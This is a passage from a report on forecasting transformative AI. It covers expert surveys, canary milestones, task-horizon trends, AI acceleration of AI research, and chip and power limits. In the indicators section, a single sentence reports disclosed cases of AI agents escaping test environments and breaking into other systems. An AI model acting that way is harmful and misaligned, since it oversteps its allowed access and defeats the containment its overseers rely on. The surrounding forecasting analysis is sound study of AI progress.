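The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a first check on such forecasters. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI progressed faster than most participants expected. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

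| AI result by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result in July 2025 was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had given it about a 1 in 43 chance, and experts about 1 in 12.

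The experts gave higher probabilities to all four results. These results came largely from the same improvement in language models, so a cautious planner might treat them as little more than one piece of evidence, with a ratio of between two and four in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

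Outside AI, the experts' forecasts of rapid change were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A planner who responded to the AI results by predicting earlier arrival for every technology would have made these errors worse.

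Across all resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so these results don't show that a trend line would also have predicted the Olympiad result.

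The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were also all close to zero, so accuracy favoured neither camp. Someone who forecasts test scores accurately may still be wrong about what high scores lead to, and 38 questions on several subjects are a small sample for judging views about the rest of the century.

The questions for 2030 could provide stronger evidence, depending on the answers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the evidence favours the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, which both groups consider far more likely, the evidence barely favours the superforecasters, by 0.99 to 0.91.

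### Testing markers over several years

Each of these experiments examines one part of the work, such as imagining futures, choosing questions or revising a belief. The scenario training lasted 45 minutes and the infrastructure workshops a day. None of the experiments had people do everything an organisation must do when it watches markers, which is to keep collecting the data after the original planners have left, agree that a threshold has been crossed even when some managers would rather not, and act before the warning is out of date.

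Phadnis and colleagues point out that evidence on whether scenarios and markers improve forecasts is scarce partly because firms seldom publish how they plan and each planner uses scenarios differently. One field study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because stronger firms are more likely to have time for it.

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in November 2025, could provide some of the missing evidence. Because the panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, it can show whether they revise their forecasts as AI develops and whether the revisions improve accuracy. It could show that a list of markers caused any improvement only if a random half of the experts received the list.

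A large home-care company could run that kind of test. It might give a random half of its 40 branches a set of markers with thresholds, ask every branch each year to predict when certain events will happen, and compare the two groups' forecasts and decisions after five years. The events would need to be local, such as a branch's clients starting to pay for robots or a nearby hospital adopting them. A national event like the insurer's draft rule happens once for all the branches, so even 40 correct forecasts of it would provide only one test of timing.

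## What AI experts say would signal transformative AI

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, looks for early warnings of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society in large ways that are hard to reverse. It calls these warnings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone start from what AI cannot yet do, whereas forecasters who build a conditional tree start from an outcome and look for events that would change its probability. Many measurements show that AI is improving, but a canary should also show that a particular transformation, or a period of much faster progress, may be close.

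The method has three steps. Researchers first interview experts from several fields about the limits of current systems and turn each limit into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking experts to list the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because they have no training in that question. A machine learning researcher can describe where today's methods fail, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Groups of experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make the second more likely. Finally, they count the arrows leaving each milestone and treat the milestones with clearly the most as canaries, or early warning signs.

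In a fuzzy cognitive map, each milestone has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and each arrow can have a weight. In a simple linear version, if memory improves from 0.2 to 0.6 and its arrow to continual learning has a weight of 0.5, continual learning rises by 0.2. These values describe how far a capability has developed, not how many years it will take, so a planner who wanted dates would have to add a delay to every arrow.

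### The first trial

Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require, whether or not anyone deploys it. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine who worked on machine learning and five other computer scientists. The rest came from fields such as philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and mathematics. Among other things, they asked the experts what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do.

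The answers produced more than 30 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. Two had the most outgoing arrows:

- **Symbol-like representations** are abstract, separate concepts that a system can recombine. Cremer and Whittlestone thought these would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They thought it would help systems to learn continually, cope with changing data and learn how to learn.

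The experts supplied the milestones, and Cremer and Whittlestone mapped them and drew the arrows between them. They left out the weights and called the results preliminary. Their later article, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), adds a second illustration, about harm from language models, and argues that the people AI affects should have a say in how society governs it.

Arrow counts also depend on how finely the map divides the milestones. The trial kept each interviewee's own terms, so "learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning" are separate milestones even though their definitions are almost the same. Flexible memory has an arrow to each, so merging the two would lower its count by one even though nothing about AI had changed.

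Even an accurate count of outgoing arrows would not identify the milestone that determines when a scenario arrives. In the home-care agency's scenario, a robot hand with a good sense of touch would have many outgoing arrows because it would help with lifting, washing and dressing. The insurer's decision to pay for robots might have none, yet it could still be the last condition to be met.

### Checking the map against AI in 2026

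Six years later, some of the milestones have clearly arrived. Others are hard to judge because the trial gave them definitions but no thresholds.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about images | Met, and now routine in chatbots |
| Mathematical reasoning | Met, up to solving famous open problems |
| Reinterpreting information without retraining | Largely met within a conversation, where a user can correct a model midway |
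| Learning efficiently from little data | Contested: models can pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read |
| Flexible memory and continual learning | Contested: systems can save notes and look them up, but the underlying model need not change |
| Conscious perception | No agreed test |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

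It is harder to judge whether AI has achieved continual learning, because people can mean different things by it. Suppose a care robot's software saves a note that a client dislikes cold hands and reads it before each visit. The robot behaves as though it has learned, but it loses the lesson if someone deletes the note, and even a thousand such notes may not add up to the judgement that a carer gains from as many visits. An expert who thinks notes are enough could say the milestone has been met, while another could say that the model itself has to change through experience.

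The order of progress partly fits the map. Grammar and mathematics, which depend only on symbol-like representations, came before continual learning, which also depends on flexible memory. But language models learn mostly from text, so one would expect them to master grammar early even without the map. Reinterpretation fits less well. Cremer and Whittlestone thought it probably required flexible memory, yet models can do it within a conversation, although their long-term memory is still disputed.

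An arrow on the map means only that one milestone makes another more likely, so a single exception doesn't refute the map. This also makes the map hard to test. Symbol-like representations have another weakness as a warning sign, because nobody saw them arrive separately. Networks may have formed them internally during training, or may have learned grammar and mathematics without them. Either way, a planner watching for such representations would probably have noticed the mathematics first.

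Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, using more computation when a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. Each can improve many cognitive abilities at once, but none is itself an ability, so none appears on the map as a milestone. The interviewers had asked what deep learning could not do, so the experts described missing abilities rather than the investment that might supply them.

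### What would change researchers' minds

A more recent interview study covers a narrower event, the automation of AI research. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, it may help build its own successors, and progress could accelerate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

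Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Participants agreed much less about which sign to watch. Of the 22 who discussed milestones or evidence, eight named coding ability, the most common answer. Five wanted a demonstration, such as a new algorithm or a model that AI had trained by itself. Three mentioned a large rise in researchers' productivity, and one of them suggested a tenfold rise. Two would watch for companies keeping their best models internal.

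These counts are approximate. One author coded the themes alone, and the researchers used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to classify participants' positions for the charts. The researchers found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts don't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

Some answers were precise enough to use. A professor in China would look for AI that can write 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. A doctoral student would look for AI that can propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a 30-billion-parameter model. The student expected AI to make research contributions of this kind within one or two years.

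Only one milestone, the task time horizon, had a measured trend that could be used to calculate a date. Four participants mentioned this milestone, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. One participant could put it "on a calendar" by assuming that the horizon doubles every four months. They thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would be 20 months, or the spring of 2027.

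### Where the researchers disagreed

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished running experiments from choosing which ones to run, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data came up in five.

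This makes research judgement more useful than coding for telling the two camps apart. Both camps expected AI to become good at coding, so success there should change few minds. One researcher at a large technology company suggested testing whether models can judge research ideas in fields they have not trained on. Steady improvement on such a test would have moved the researcher towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate.

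Company researchers and academics explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail as models improved. Some academics thought that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors, and others said that university colleagues might mock anyone who discussed an intelligence explosion. A planner who consulted only one group would hear much more agreement, for reasons that may have little to do with the evidence.

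They also disagreed about whether outsiders will be able to see the most capable systems. Of the 20 participants with a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected increasing internal use of a broader group, models with advanced coding or research abilities. Participants who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and scarce computing power, while those who expected release cited the need for revenue.

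If companies keep their best models internal, a year without impressive releases could mean either that progress has slowed or that it has accelerated without the public seeing it. To tell which, a planner would need information from inside the companies, such as what share of their computing power they reserve for research.

### Which of these milestones have arrived

Companies have published some figures of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday. These companies have therefore largely reached the coding milestone, about a year after the interviews.

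Neither figure shows a tenfold rise in productivity. AI would have to remove 90% of the time the whole job takes, including time spent choosing experiments and waiting for results. The OpenAI figure is also limited because it measures how much work the agents do, not how much of it is useful. Anthropic has said it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, which would be closer to the productivity milestone than any measure of how much code is written.

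One of the interviewed researchers warned that people might reach a threshold for automation and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Another, who works on forecasting, said that generally, the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it can track the danger it is meant to indicate. For example, it is easy to check whether AI writes 90% of the code, but planners want to know whether AI research has become self-sustaining, which is far harder to observe.

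### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

Large surveys ask researchers for the date directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It defined HLMI more strictly than Cremer and Whittlestone did, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked separately about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

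| Question | Median date in 2022 survey | Median date in 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

Both dates moved a long way in about a year. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and its success probably changed many minds. But the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the 2022 survey on two, so some of the change may be due to differences in who answered.

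An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines being able to do every task. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats both questions as asking what is feasible, so slow deployment would not explain the gap. On that reading, the answers are inconsistent, and respondents seem to imagine something different when they think about whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues also note that expert surveys give substantially different results when the framing of a question changes.

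The wording of a question can shift the forecast date further than a year of striking AI progress did. Adamczewski recommends using the whole range of answers instead of the median. When he combines the researchers' answers to the two questions, the result is a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range does little to help a planner decide when to build a training centre, but it reflects what the researchers know more accurately than the median does.

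Respondents also had to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, so the survey's dates leave out one important obstacle, a decision to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If governments acted on that view, the first survey's dates could be too early even if its respondents had judged the technology correctly.

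### Newer panels

In its April and May 2026 questions, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

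The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century that AGI exists. Including that chance moves the year by which agreement is as likely as not to about 2057, using linear interpolation between the published figures.

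LEAP's definition is easier to meet than the Grace survey's in most ways. It excludes physical work, allows AI to cost more than people and doesn't require AI to be best at everything. Yet LEAP's date is later than the Grace survey's 2047. This doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2026, because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it requires a commercial product and a majority of the panel. Differences like these are why a planner shouldn't join medians from different surveys into a trend.

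Repeated answers from the same people are more informative. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale that places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These changes are modest, though the second survey came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

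The LEAP panel also gave a figure of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. This is the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to say that the scenario best matches reality, not the probability that it will happen. Someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute changed its wording after a reader pointed this out.

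### How the panels have done so far

Experts have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The model solved five of 15 problems, so a couple of lucky answers would have changed the score noticeably, but the forecast was still off by about five years.

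LEAP's forecast on mathematics was also better than the 2024 survey's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Most therefore thought this more likely than not, but a forecast for 2040 gave planners little warning that OpenAI would publish a solution in 2026.

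Some forecasters have been more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly right, though this group was unusual in that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Todd similarly finds that AI company leaders only slightly overestimated progress over 18 months, while experts underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. When he scored his own predictions, most of his errors were also underestimates.

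The most optimistic people are not necessarily right about everything. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Experts can be wrong by years about what AI can do and still be right about how slowly the economy changes. Predictions about the next 18 months also test how well a person understands a current trend, which may end before transformative AI arrives.

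### Asking for reasons instead of dates

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with other American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the other adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of American workers.

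In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. An average of the answers would hide this pattern. The groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect employment. This gives planners a reason to track how well AI performs ordinary work, because the evidence could also bring the two groups' views on employment closer together.

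Reasons are also easier to check than distant dates. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then, but a claim that AI can't judge research ideas, or that it needs a new kind of memory, may prove false within a year or two. The first canary trial shows that such claims can be wrong or badly defined. Even so, a planner can drop an obstacle when AI overcomes it, and give less weight to experts who keep the same dates even as AI overcomes the obstacles they named.

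Interviewers can also ask how much a marker should change a forecast. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. If it rose from the superforecasters' 8%, the marker has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Seeing the marker would then more than double their probability of rapid acceleration, though they would still consider it unlikely.

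## What measured AI trends and constraints say about timing

Experts' reasons are easier to check when someone is already measuring what the experts disagree about. Sarma and colleagues list the signals of AI timing that strategists cite most often and rate how robust each one is. One signal is scaling, or training models with more computing power and data, which has so far improved models at a fairly predictable rate.

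| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Better AI needs it but may also need other things |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continued gains from scaling | Medium | Could end if methods or tests change |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and modest changes in assumptions move them a lot |
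| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree about how AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Computing power and investment are inputs, which are fairly easy to measure. The date and the economic effect, which planners most want to know, are at the bottom of the list. The highly rated signals may also be less independent than they look. Sarma and colleagues point out that the boldest predictions often come from the companies that invest the most, so spending and forecasts can reinforce each other.

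### Five indicators and the disputes behind them

The RAND report also suggests five indicators to follow and links each to a question on which forecasters disagree. It describes the situation in early 2026, and some of its entries are already out of date.

| Indicator | Disputed question | Status in early 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Are today's methods enough for human-level AI? | Well below experts on the most novel tasks | **Overtaken:** AI has solved famous open problems |
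| Automation of AI research | Will AI speed up its own development? | AI helps with programming, and people direct strategy and form new hypotheses | **Partly overtaken:** agents do much more of the work, but people still set priorities |
| Economic usefulness | How long is the gap between capability and economic change? | Some workers gain, but national statistics show no effect | Still broadly right for productivity |
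| Investment in computing | Do returns shrink at very large scale? | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Unclear: newer figures cover total chip supply, not single runs |
| Security-sensitive abilities | Can models carry out operations as well as describe them? | Limited ability to do so alone | **Overtaken** for hacking |

The entry on reasoning was doubtful from the start. It lists ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation, as a test on which models performed well below experts, but another chapter of the same report gives Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a score of roughly 85%. On hacking, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems.

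Sarma and colleagues warn against letting the indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Meaningful thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

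This history is weak evidence about thresholds an organisation has tied to an action in advance, as the home-care agency did. But the other reasons are sound and favour small, reversible actions. One indicator can reasonably trigger a review or a pilot, but a decision to abandon the training centre should depend on several.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Most of the measurements below are evidence about which of these paths AI is following.

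### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

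A planner can extend this trend to estimate when models will reach a threshold such as a working month, or about 167 hours. That is 2.6 doublings above the starting horizon of 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in 9.5 months, around September 2027. If doubling took seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, they would reach it in about 18 months, in mid-2028. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true horizon today were half as long, models would reach the threshold one doubling time later.

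The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days (METR, 2026). The rise from one hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026 implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the latest estimate, though the tasks changed in between.

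Single readings can be very noisy. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. Soon afterwards METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast "much too conservative". But the Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that models would take 13 months to cross at the current rate. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it is based on different tasks, so this is not a clean test.

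### From test tasks to real research

The September 2027 date is for a marker, not transformative AI. The two differ partly because the horizon describes tasks that AI completes only half the time. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its horizon at an 80% success rate is about a third as long, so 27 hours becomes less than nine. To reach 167 hours at a 50% success rate, the model would have to cut its fatal mistakes per hour by a factor of six.

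The tasks also have checkable answers, unlike much valuable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks METR added that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the distinction many AI researchers drew in interviews between running experiments and choosing which ones to run.

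Results from inside AI companies are lower too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If those hours are skilled human time, the agents' horizon on this work is perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Performance also varies widely by type of task. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

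Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at an 80% success rate. He converts a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and compares them with data on internal work at OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

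These comparisons depend on Naam's conversion, because METR did not test the models on the companies' internal tasks. Agents' unreliability on short tasks may explain part of the gap. If agents were equally likely to make a mistake in every minute of a task, those that complete 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes, not 12. They must therefore fail many short tasks for reasons other than length. Naam considers the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them, the agents would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's.

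Success on real research tasks is a more valid marker for a scenario about automated AI research than METR's horizon, but outsiders can compare the horizon more easily across companies. Neither gives a date for broad changes in society. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the chart measures software engineering. The home-care agency might use the horizon to judge when AI could write most of a robot's software. Hospitals, insurers and clients would still have to decide whether to use the robot, and the tasks it couldn't automate would limit its usefulness.

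### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most important accelerant is AI's effect on AI research. METR had unusual access to evidence on this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

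This result means that AI sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 60% of the rise. Without AI's help, the pace would have been 1.4, so AI multiplied it by about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.4). The rest of the rise might come from more computing power or more staff, and growth in either could slow for reasons unrelated to AI's ability.

Even so, the effect on timing could be large. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace, and the whole interval gives a range of 16 months to three years. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors without people, less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes the acceleration will continue, but one measured increase is little evidence of how long it will last.

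Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Measuring a change of pace is also difficult in principle. METR's comparison uses an index that combines results from many tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. If points near the top of an index are easier to gain than points lower down, progress will seem to accelerate even when nothing else has changed. Horizons have a similar problem, since moving from one hour to two may be harder or easier than moving from 80 to 160.

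Companies' surveys of their own staff are weaker evidence still. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and broad questions, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR experiment that supports this concern. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

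More code does not necessarily speed up research proportionally, as Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses in a post giving his own opinion. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would only double their output. If a company writes many times more code, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code adds little. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) separates inputs, such as the use of agents, from outputs, such as the number of experiments. A planner should give the inputs less weight. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, but high spending could mean that agents are very useful or that they are expensive and wasteful.

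According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company judged in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It met its deadline for the intern, but by its own definition and measurements. It expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. Like the chip industry's roadmaps, a published target can influence what a company works on as well as predict it.

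### What the mathematics adds

Mathematics provides clearer evidence that AI can produce research ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can solve approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released an AI proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026).

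These results count strongly against the view that AI can only rearrange known answers. Training-data contamination can't explain them, because nobody had the answers. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose a research direction, since people already knew that these problems mattered and a computer can check a formal proof. They also don't make AI training faster by themselves. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and an algorithm with a low exponent can still be slow in practice.

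Three computer scientists who found a better way to compute minimum spanning trees, the sets of connections with the smallest total weight that link a whole network, were unusually clear about AI's share of the work. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, Aaronson reports in a November post. For a planner, the useful trend would be how often AI contributes this much in fields where checking results requires a laboratory or years of observation.

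The number of papers would be a poor measure of research progress. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice the usual number, but its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

### Chips, power and data

Chip supply is an obstacle to both capability and deployment, because developers need chips for training and experiments, and customers need them to run models. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

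Training runs have grown faster than this, by four to six times a year since 2010 according to Sarma and colleagues. If the largest run uses 5% of a year's new chips and keeps growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share will double every year, and it will need every new chip in the world after a little over four years. Before then, either chip production would have to speed up or the growth of training runs would have to slow.

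But task horizons grew faster in the same period that chip growth slowed, so chip supply has not determined the short-term pace. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. According to the RAND report, the best evidence about scaling will probably come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides of the dispute expect test scores to keep rising, so the important question is whether those runs help with new kinds of problems.

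A planner interested in deployment needs Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The estimate covers all the chips sold so far, while the 2.5-fold figure covers only new sales, so using 2.5 for deployment as well would underestimate how many agents companies have recently been able to add.

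Data centres also need electricity. In September 2026 the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, by Epoch AI's estimate. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and new chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the electricity needed for each year's new chips will still grow about 1.8-fold a year. A shortage of power can limit capability if developers can't supply one very large training run, and deployment if they can't run enough models for their customers. Power is useful as a marker because outsiders can see a data centre under construction long before anyone trains a model there.

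High-quality text may run short as well. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the stock of public, human-written text of this kind sometime between 2026 and 2032. This is an obstacle to capability, but a smaller one in mathematics and software, where models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Money

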